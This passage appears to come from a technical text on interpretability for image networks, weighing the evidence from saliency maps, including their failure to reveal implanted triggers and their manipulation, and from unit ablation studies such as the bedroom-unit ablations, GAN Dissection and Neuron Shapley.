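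These experiments are fairly good at showing whether a map can confirm a suspicion. Birchfield, for example, knew which corner to check. Finding an unknown cue is much harder, because the user has to notice a pattern across many maps and work out what it means.

Julius Adebayo, who led the work on randomisation tests, studied this harder case with other colleagues in 2022. They trained networks that verifiably relied on planted artefacts, and assessed the explanations as if the user did not know what the artefact was. Attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map that highlights the background does not show whether the network uses the blur, the colours or the scenery. The maps could also suggest that a network relied on an artefact when it did not.

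In 2023 Stephen Casper and colleagues implanted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network. Each trigger makes the network predict a class chosen in advance. Even on images that contained the triggers, the 16 attribution methods they tried often failed to identify them. An auditor would have a harder task, since they wouldn't usually have images that contain an unknown trigger. An attribution map that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that a network has no hidden shortcuts.

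### Maps that change while predictions stay the same

In the toy network with two wheel units, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), raising a + b from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output only from 0.99 to 1. But both gradients fall from 1 to 0, so the gradients no longer highlight either unit.

Real networks have many such thresholds, and an attacker can search for them. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues altered photographs in ways that people could not see and that left the predicted class the same, but the attribution maps changed greatly. In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues used similar changes to make the map resemble a picture of their choice. They traced the problem to the curvature of the network's output surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a small change in the input can greatly change the gradient's direction.

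Also in 2019, Juyeon Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the network's weights without changing the photographs. The new network was nearly as accurate as the original, but its attribution maps were misleading. This matters when a network's developer has an interest in what an auditor sees.

A gradient map that changes in this way may be correct at both points, since the gradients differ. But each map then applies to such a small neighbourhood that it gives little information about the photograph as people see it.

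Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to make the maps more stable by changing how the network learns. They start from a single-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where w is the vector of weights and H a smooth activation function. Its gradient is H′(w · x) · w, so between an image x and a nearby image x′ it can change by at most

max |H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

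Less curvature and smaller weights therefore make the map more stable. The formula gives no limit for a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and doesn't directly cover deep networks, but it suggests trying to reduce curvature and weight size. The team used adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors, and added a step that blurs the activation maps of an early layer.

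The table compares normal training (N), adversarial training (A) and adversarial training with blurring (B). Instability measures how much the plain gradient map changes relative to the change in the class scores, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Accuracy: N | A | B | Instability: N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
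| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable when random noise was added to the image, and blurring improved stability under noise further. But by the measure in the table, the blurred networks were still slightly less stable than normally trained ones. Other filters sometimes did better. A median filter lowered the instability to 10.01 on Fashion-MNIST, and a mean filter lowered it to 2.52 on ImageNette. Accuracy fell sharply, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Stability under random noise is also a weaker property than resistance to changes designed to move the map, and this approach can't help explain a network that already exists.

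Ordinary training can also shift attribution maps. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared the maps of three convolutional networks for chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning. They measured the IoU between the highlighted regions, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

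| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions differently. A claim that a network has "stable explanations" is therefore incomplete without the attribution method. Fine-tuning changes the network, and a faithful map should change with it, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. A high score doesn't prove that a map is faithful, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the image would score 1.

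### Adding the same function to every class score

Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret pointed out a more basic problem with maps of the raw class score. Take any function g(x) of the image and add it to the scores of all classes. The softmax probability of class c becomes

exp(S(c) + g) / Σₖ exp(S(k) + g) = exp(g) · exp(S(c)) / (exp(g) · Σₖ exp(S(k))) = P(c)

The factor exp(g) cancels, so every probability stays the same for every image. But the gradient of the class score changes from ∂S(c)/∂x to ∂S(c)/∂x + ∂g/∂x, and g can be anything.

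For example, let a network have two input pixels and two classes, "car" and "bus", and let g = 5x₂ − 3x₁.

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "car" | 3x₁ | 5x₂ |
| Score for "bus" | 0 | 5x₂ − 3x₁ |
| "Car" minus "bus" | 3x₁ | 3x₁ |
| Gradient of the "car" score | (3, 0) | (0, 5) |

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is 3x₁ in both networks. But the map for "car" highlights only the first pixel in the first network and only the second pixel in the second. In the second network, x₂ raises the scores for "car" and "bus" equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

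Standard classification training compares the softmax probabilities with the correct classes, so it doesn't directly determine g. Trained networks may not contain a misleading g, but a plausible map of the raw score can't rule one out. The problem also affects Integrated Gradients and other methods when they explain a raw score. It disappears when they explain the difference between two class scores or the logarithm of a probability, because g cancels in both. This is another reason to use either of these quantities to explain why the network preferred one class to another.

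### An impossibility theorem

One of the main advantages claimed for Integrated Gradients is completeness, which means that its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness can make attributions useless for a common purpose, predicting how the output would respond if a feature changed somewhat.

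The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the network's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values from economics.

Choose a feature, a range around its current value, and two ways in which the output might behave within that range, such as rising and falling. A user sees the attribution and has to decide which behaviour the network has. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising falling networks in the worst case, and specificity the same probability for rising ones. Then, for any rule the user might apply to the attribution,

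specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the network scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range and that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

An example with a single pixel shows why it holds. The pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. There are three networks, and their outputs follow straight lines between the values in the table.

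| Output at 0 | at 0.7 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 | Behaviour near 0.8 | Attribution | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | rises | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | falls | 1 | −2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | constant | 1 | 0 |

With only one pixel, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. This difference is 1 in every row, however the output behaves near 0.8. Raising the output at 0 to 1 would make the attribution 0 in every row without changing the output near 0.8. For images with many pixels, the proof uses networks that depend on only one pixel, and linearity reduces these to the case in the table.

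A pixel can have a positive attribution even if increasing its value wouldn't increase the score, and a pixel with zero attribution can still be relevant.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The last column shows that the gradient identifies the behaviour correctly in this example, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always can for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to SmoothGrad either, but that doesn't make SmoothGrad reliable for larger changes. If the network is linear, all the usual methods work.

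Training might never produce such networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten trained networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used attribution methods to judge whether raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. All the methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, were close to random guessing. On small tables of data, such as chemical measurements of wines, the simpler methods sometimes did much better than chance.

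These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but the image test was unusually demanding. It evaluated attributions for individual pixels, whose effects are tiny, whereas people generally look at whole regions of a map. An attribution map could be useless for a single pixel and still be informative about a larger region, such as a dog's face.

### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on many altered inputs to answer it. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, or whether the output stays constant. Assume also that the output changes by at most L per unit of change in the pixel. A test that tries n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

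1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 0.6, so five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs for ten pixels, and a photograph has tens of thousands of pixels.

Nobody can test every possible change to a photograph this way, but checking a specific suspicion takes far fewer changes. To find out whether a network relies on a hospital's watermark, an auditor can replace the watermark with several plausible backgrounds and compare the outputs. The replacements have to look natural, for the same reason as in a deletion test. The auditor also has to think of the watermark first, though an attribution map may suggest which region to try.

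## How units are ablated and what the experiments found

Attribution methods estimate how an output would respond to a change. Ablation makes the change and measures the response.

### The procedure

To ablate a convolutional unit, the experimenter replaces every value in its activation map, usually with zero, for every image. If a ReLU directly follows the filter, setting the filter's weights and bias to zero also zeroes the map, because ReLU(0) = 0. All other weights keep their trained values.

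Engineers also remove units to make networks smaller, a practice called pruning, but they usually retrain the network afterwards so that the remaining units can compensate. Ablation experiments skip the retraining because they test which units the existing network depends on.

Experimenters can measure the damage from ablation by comparing a classifier's accuracy before and after. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly, and class accuracy is the share for images of one class. For a network that generates pictures, they compare the pictures it produces before and after.

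Experiments also differ in how many units they remove and how they choose them. A *single ablation* removes one unit and restores it before testing the next, so a layer of 512 units takes 512 runs through the test images. Testing every group of units is impossible, as 512 units form more than 10³⁵ sets of 20. *Cumulative ablation* therefore removes units one after another in a fixed order, either random or based on a ranking, and records the accuracy after each step. *Greedy ablation* tests all the remaining units at every step and removes the one whose loss lowers accuracy the most. Removing ten units from a layer of 256 this way takes 2,515 runs for a single class.

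### Networks that memorise

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used cumulative ablation to compare networks that learn a pattern with networks that memorise. They forced some networks to memorise by shuffling the labels on some or all of the training images. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then removed units in random orders. In the two convolutional networks, they removed units only from the last three layers.

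Accuracy on the training images started near 100% in every network, but as units were ablated it fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled class labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to hold something the network needs.

Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and correct training labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with various training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. When the team used this area to choose among 48 settings, they picked one of the five best 83% of the time, but the very best only 13%. This result is useful for whole networks, but it doesn't show what any particular unit does.

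### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues then asked whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones the network needs most. They measured this preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all the other classes. For a convolutional unit, each activation map is first averaged to a single number. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on all other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if all classes activate the unit equally and 1 if only one class activates it.

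A unit can have high selectivity without preferring a single class. Suppose a unit responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes and not at all to the rest. Its μ_rest is 99/999 of μ_max, and its selectivity is 0.82. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two of them and not at all to the rest scores 0.80. Morcos and colleagues point out a different weakness in the measure: it gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. They repeated their experiments with mutual information, which counts that information, and got similar results.

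The researchers removed units one at a time and measured how much the loss, the quantity that training minimises, increased on test images. A larger increase means more damage. In the MNIST network, selectivity and damage had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ResNet-50, highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones.

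The negative correlation between selectivity and damage came mostly from early layers, and there was no relationship within later layers. Removing units from early layers generally did more damage, and selectivity rose with depth, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance and that methods for understanding networks through highly selective units "may be misleading". They found that batch normalisation makes units less selective and networks more robust to ablation, and suggested that selective units might even be harmful. They didn't test selectivity for features such as wheels or fur, and they say it is unclear whether their results apply to that kind of selectivity.

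### The bed unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the single ablations but looked at each class separately. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places.

Unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on the 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

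These results are consistent because overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies when every class has the same number of test images. A drop of 0.2 points in the average of 365 classes is a total loss of 73 points across the classes. "Youth hostel" and "bedroom" account for 38 of those points, which is about half, allowing for rounding.

In the three AlexNet layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, ablating any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

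The two teams' findings on selectivity are compatible for the same reason. Suppose that removing a selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 36.5 points and doesn't affect the other 364 classes, while removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy then falls by 0.1 points for the selective unit and 0.5 points for the unselective one. Removing the selective unit does less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in their AlexNet.

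They also removed units greedily for each class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same validation images, which would make these averages somewhat too high.

To test whether units are special in this respect, the team randomly rotated the layer's axes, as in the earlier experiment, and removed the new directions one at a time. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a unit. This result connects the labels to the computation more directly than the drop in the number of detectors did, because removing a direction changes the input to later layers.

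Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets and tested it on units from two others that had started from different random weights. The classifier predicted the class correctly for 38.7% of units when given each unit's IoU with every concept in Broden, and for 38.1% when given its class selectivity for every class. With 512 test units, the difference is three units, so neither measure is better. Both results are far above chance for 365 classes, which is good evidence that a unit's response to images is related to its role.

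### How strong is the effect?

In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) accept that some selective units are critical for individual classes, but add that many are unimportant. (Barrett and Morcos had also worked on the original experiments.) They put the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest change in any class's accuracy when it is ablated at about −0.22. A loss of accuracy counts as a negative change, so the negative correlation means that ablating more selective units tends to cause larger losses. But this correlation explains only about 5% of the variation. Zhou and colleagues had called the relationship particularly strong, which seems overstated if the figure is right.

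Noise may also inflate the largest drop. Zhou and colleagues tested each unit on 365 classes and reported the worst result, and the worst of many noisy results tends to look bad even if the unit has no systematic effect.

The size of this bias can be estimated. Suppose that removing a unit has no systematic effect on any class, but changes some borderline predictions at random. It turns a share f of the images in a class from right to wrong, and the same share from wrong to right. With n images in the class, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy is about

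√(2f/n)

The Places test set has 200 images per class. If f is 2%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, and the largest of 365 independent losses is typically about 2.9 times that, or 4 points. The table compares this with ImageNet, which has more classes and fewer test images per class.

| Dataset | Classes | Images per class | Worst drop by chance, f = 2% | Worst drop by chance, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
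| Places | 365 | 200 | about 4 points | about 7 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | about 9 points | about 14 points |

On ImageNet, a ten-point drop in the worst class could easily be chance. On Places, such a drop by chance would require ablating the unit to change about 12% of the predictions in each direction, which is a lot for one unit out of 256. The drops of 23 and 50 points are far too large to be chance. Chance would also create gains as large as the losses, but Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains. The bias probably adds a few points to many of the reported drops on Places, but it can't account for the main finding. Random changes also weaken the measured correlation with selectivity, so the true one may be somewhat stronger than −0.22.

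### Twenty units for ski resorts

In 2020, Bau and colleagues avoided much of this bias by ranking units on training images and measuring the loss of accuracy on held-out ones. They used the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 whose units they had labelled, and scored each scene class by balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The team removed these four units, then the top 20, and finally all units except the top 20.

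| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern holds for other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 units for each class in turn, balanced accuracy for that class fell to 53.0% on average. When they kept only those 20, it fell by just 3.6 points.

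The first of these results is strong evidence that the network needs those units to recognise the class. The result of keeping only the top 20 units is harder to interpret. A balanced accuracy of 77.7% could mean that the reduced network recognises every ski resort but also mistakes 45% of all other scenes for one. Its accuracy over all classes is only 2.1%, so it does not work as a general scene classifier. The 20 units carry enough information to separate ski resorts from most other scenes, but the original network may still use the other 492 to rule out similar classes.

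The same unit can be among the top 20 for many classes. With 365 classes and 20 places on each list, there are 7,300 places for 512 units, so a unit appears on about 14 lists on average. This makes sense if the units detect things such as snow and trees, which occur in many kinds of scene.

Bau and colleagues also compared units' importance with their interpretability. Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoU scores than units that ranked there for one class or none. The well-labelled units therefore do contribute to classification, at least as a group. But this correlation doesn't guarantee that the network uses a particular unit in the way its label suggests.

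A separate experiment supports the importance ranking. The team made tiny changes to 1,000 photographs so that the network would misclassify them. The units whose activity changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the new one. When the team altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, the detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active.

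### Removing groups of similar units

Some brain regions respond mainly to faces or to places, and damage to such a region can impair one kind of recognition and spare others. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, looked for something similar in an AlexNet trained without class labels.

They first found the units that responded significantly more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other kinds of image. They then trained a classifier on the network's final features to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and it reached a top-5 accuracy of 61.5%. Finally, they set all the face units in every layer to zero and measured the change for each class, then repeated this for the body, scene and word units.

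ImageNet has no "face" class, and removing the face units mainly lowered accuracy on several dog breeds and on objects often photographed with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". Accuracy on the ten most affected classes fell by an average of 53.2 points. Removing the scene units instead raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the loss on another, so the 53.2-point drop doesn't come from picking the worst of 1,000 noisy results. When they removed the same number of random units, no class lost much more accuracy than the others.

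The experiment is convincing about what the groups do, but each group is large and spans many layers, so it provides little evidence about single units. It also shows that a label based on a few kinds of image can be too narrow. The only objects in the first set of test images were cars and guitars, so a unit that responds to both human and animal faces would look like a detector of human faces.

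When Prince and colleagues removed a group of units, the classes that had activated the group more strongly in the intact network tended to lose more accuracy. The average correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.57. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a unit's activation hardly predicted the effect of removing it, but they compared different units on the same photograph, while Prince and colleagues compared different classes for the same group of units. Activation can therefore help predict which classes will lose accuracy when a group is removed, even if it is nearly useless for predicting which units matter for a given photograph.

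*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports the same contrast in networks that recognise emotions. Setting the emotion-selective units to zero reduced performance by as much as 80%, with larger effects in deeper layers, while zeroing the same number of random units barely changed it.

### Choosing units by their contribution

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) chose which units to remove by their estimated effect on the output instead of their activity. They used Integrated Gradients to calculate how much each unit in a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find groups of units that tend to contribute together. The autoencoder approximates each image's contributions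 as a sum of a few patterns, called modes, each of which gives a weight to every unit in the layer.

For each ImageNet class, the team found the mode most closely correlated with it, then removed the units with the largest weights in that mode. For the "black widow" spider class, they used the two most closely correlated modes. Removing 2% of the units greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units produced a network that could recognise little besides that class.

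The team also built modes from the units' activations and compared them with the contribution modes across many classes. With the contribution modes, removing fewer units was enough to destroy recognition of the class. Both kinds of mode were tested the same way, so this is good evidence that contributions are a better guide than activations to which units matter. The absolute effects may be a little too large, because the test images came from the same validation set that the team had used to find the modes.

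Selectivity can also mislead someone who wants to strengthen a class instead of removing it. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a unit with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. A search for cat units would find it, but amplifying it would strengthen "dog" more than "cat". Choosing units by selectivity alone produced the intended change in 58.9% of attempts. Using only units that were more selective for the target class than for any other raised this to 76.3%.

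Other recent experiments extend ablation to different parts of a network or to other kinds of model. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) ranks individual weights by size, removes them in bands, and then retrains the network. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) suppresses and stimulates face-selective units in a model that handles several kinds of input. Suppressing them impaired face recognition. When the experimenters pushed 15% of them towards their response to faces, the model's output indicated a face for nearly every image.

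### Removing objects from generated pictures

Ablating a unit changes the score or class a classifier produces, but in an image generator it changes the visible image. A classifier's units respond to an image, whereas a generator's units are active before the image exists. A generator unit that is active where a tree appears may help to draw the tree, or it may only be active at the same time as the units that do.

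Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, tested this on generative adversarial networks that produce pictures of churches, kitchens and other scenes. They switched units off by setting them to zero, and switched them on by setting them to their average value at places where the object appears. A segmentation model then measured how much of the picture the object covered. The *average causal effect* of a set of units on an object is

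effect = (share of pixels with the units on) − (share of pixels with the units off)

If trees cover 30% of the pixels with a set of units on and 4% with them off, the effect is 0.26. (Bau and colleagues also divide this difference by how common the object normally is, so that rare and common objects can be compared.) A second set, with shares of 35% and 9%, also has an effect of 0.26. But if trees normally cover 10% of the pixels, switching off the first set removes most of the trees, and switching off the second removes hardly any. A large average effect therefore doesn't guarantee that switching the units off will remove the object.

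To find the best set of units, the team gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1, starting from its IoU with the object. They then adjusted the strengths together to increase the effect, with a penalty for using many units, and kept the 20 units with the greatest final strength. For trees, ranking units by final strength worked better than ranking them by IoU alone.

Choosing units by IoU alone still works fairly well. In 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees from a generator of church pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The labels identified units that help draw trees, although almost half of the tree area remained after those units were removed.

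Some units seemed to cause visible faults. For *GAN Dissection*, people looked at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of 512 units and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units whose pictures contained obvious flaws. The team then measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike. Removing the 20 units lowered the distance from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units gave 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired pictures 72.4% of the time.

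*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, reports an improvement from 52.87 to 32.11. The exact figures differ, but the gain is similar. Both tests used pictures in which the faulty units were highly active, so the improvement in an average picture would presumably be smaller.

Some objects could not be removed completely. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but the tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator learns to treat some objects as optional and others, such as chairs in a conference room, as essential to the scene.

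A simpler explanation is that more than 20 units draw the chairs. In other generators, the team found 31 units that matched tables or their parts and 65 that matched sofas. Removing 40 or 60 chair units would help decide between the two explanations.

Adding objects also depended on the scene. The team switched on 20 door units at one position in a picture of a church. On a building, a door often appeared in a size and style that suited the wall, and the change worked especially well where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, no door appeared. The signal still reached the later layers, but it affected the final ones less than it did on a building. The door units therefore help to cause doors, but whether a door appears also depends on what the rest of the network is generating at that spot.

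## Why an ablation result can mislead

Ablation tests a unit's effect directly, but the result can mislead. Removing a useful unit may do no damage, because another unit does the same job. Removing a unit may also do more damage than the lost information explains, because the replacement value gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Even an accurate measurement of the damage may not reveal what the unit does.

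### Units with a backup

In the toy network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) at a = b = 1, removing either wheel unit leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. The network may therefore use a unit even if removing that unit alone doesn't change the output.

Real networks contain a lot of redundancy. Barrett and colleagues report that researchers have removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of performance. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites an experiment on a small network trained on MNIST, in which removing two units together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

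Training with dropout can encourage such backups. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network can guard against the random loss of units by storing the same information in enough of them to survive the dropout rate. They tested this on fully connected networks trained on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. All the networks kept most of their training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels.

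A backup can also be silent until another unit fails. Suppose that unit a suppresses unit b:

b = ReLU(1 − a) and y = a + b

When a = 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Removing a raises b to 1, so y doesn't change. This is compensation rather than redundancy, because the ablation activates the substitute. Ablating b alone would also change nothing, because b is already 0 in the intact network. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied this kind of "self-repair" in language models in 2024, but their results may not carry over to convolutional networks.

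### Removing units together

Amjad and colleagues chose cumulative ablation because single ablations often have a negligible effect in networks with many redundant units. They ranked units by measures such as mutual information with the class and removed them from the top or bottom of the ranking. They used fully connected networks and averaged the results over 35 to 50 training runs.

One network, trained on CIFAR-10, had 500 units in its fourth hidden layer. It lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the highest-ranked units were removed, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Most of the informative units in this layer evidently had substitutes. In the third hidden layer, by contrast, about 70 of that layer's 250 units were active. Removing them ended the network's ability to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

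Amjad and colleagues also confirmed through cumulative ablation that ranking units from all layers together can make informative units look unimportant. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network this way, removing the least informative units did more damage than removing random ones, because most of the least informative units were in the first layer. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative units generally did the most damage. This held for ReLU networks trained with dropout or a penalty on large weights, but the results were inconclusive for networks with batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use.

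The effect of removing a unit in cumulative ablation depends on which units were removed before it. In the toy network, the first unit removed seems useless and the second seems to carry the whole score. The opposite problem arises when units work only as a pair. If y = ReLU(a + b − 1) and a = b = 1, removing either unit takes y from 1 to 0. The losses from the two single ablations then add up to 2, although y was only 1. Amjad and colleagues give a related example in which the class depends on whether exactly one of two units is active. Each unit alone carries no information about the class, so a ranking by mutual information would put both at the bottom.

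### Shapley values for units

One way to remove the dependence on order is to average over all orders, as the Shapley–Shubik method does for pixels. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, calculated such Shapley values for units. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are left, and let n be the number of units. The value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

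The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula measures how much unit i adds to each possible set of the other units.

In the toy network at a = b = 1, with the score as the performance, V is 0 when both units are missing and 1 when at least one is present. Unit a adds 1 when b is missing and 0 when b is present, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Unit b has the same value, and the two add up to the full score. The Shapley value therefore credits both units, whereas ablating either one alone leaves the score unchanged.

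It doesn't show how they work together, though. The three small networks described so far all produce the same values:

| Relation between a and b | Loss without a | Loss without b | Loss without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| b is a silent backup for a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the last network, b contributes nothing to the score when the network is intact, but it gets half the credit because of what it would do if a were missing.

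Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. They computed the values on half of the validation images and measured accuracy on the other half, so the drop isn't due to choosing and testing on the same images. They had to remove about twice as many filters to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing when they used conductance, the gradient-based measure described earlier. Shapley values were also better than single ablations at finding the filters that mattered to particular classes, such as "zebra". This is fairly direct evidence that interactions between units matter in a real convolutional network.

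The method also finds units that lower accuracy. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on the faces of black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

The main drawback is the computing time. An exact calculation would need a test for every possible set of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of removal. They stopped each run once the network was effectively broken, and concentrated the sampling on filters near the border of the top 100. The calculation still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Conductance took 19 hours in their implementation, so the comparison between the two methods was fair in that respect.

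Shapley values still underrate redundant units in a large network. Removing about 10% of the filters at random breaks Inception-v3, and after that no filter adds much. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network works normally up to this point and then fails completely. A filter without a backup gets credit whenever it is among the first 10% removed, a probability of 0.1. A filter with one backup gets credit only if both are among the first 10% and the backup is removed first, a probability of 0.1²/2 = 0.005. Its value is therefore a twentieth of the other filter's, whereas in the toy network a backup only halves a unit's value. A low Shapley value in a large network is thus weak evidence that a unit is unused.

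### What replaces the activation

An ablated unit still passes some value to the next layer. Amjad and colleagues point out that, in a fully connected network, fixing a unit at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases. Different constants therefore create different networks.

Experimenters can replace a unit's activation with zero, its mean, or its value on another image. They can also search for the constant that does the least damage, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). To compare these in the toy network, suppose half of all pictures contain a wheel, so a and b are both 1 in those pictures and 0 in the rest. The table gives the average squared change in y over all pictures.

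| Replacement | Only a replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
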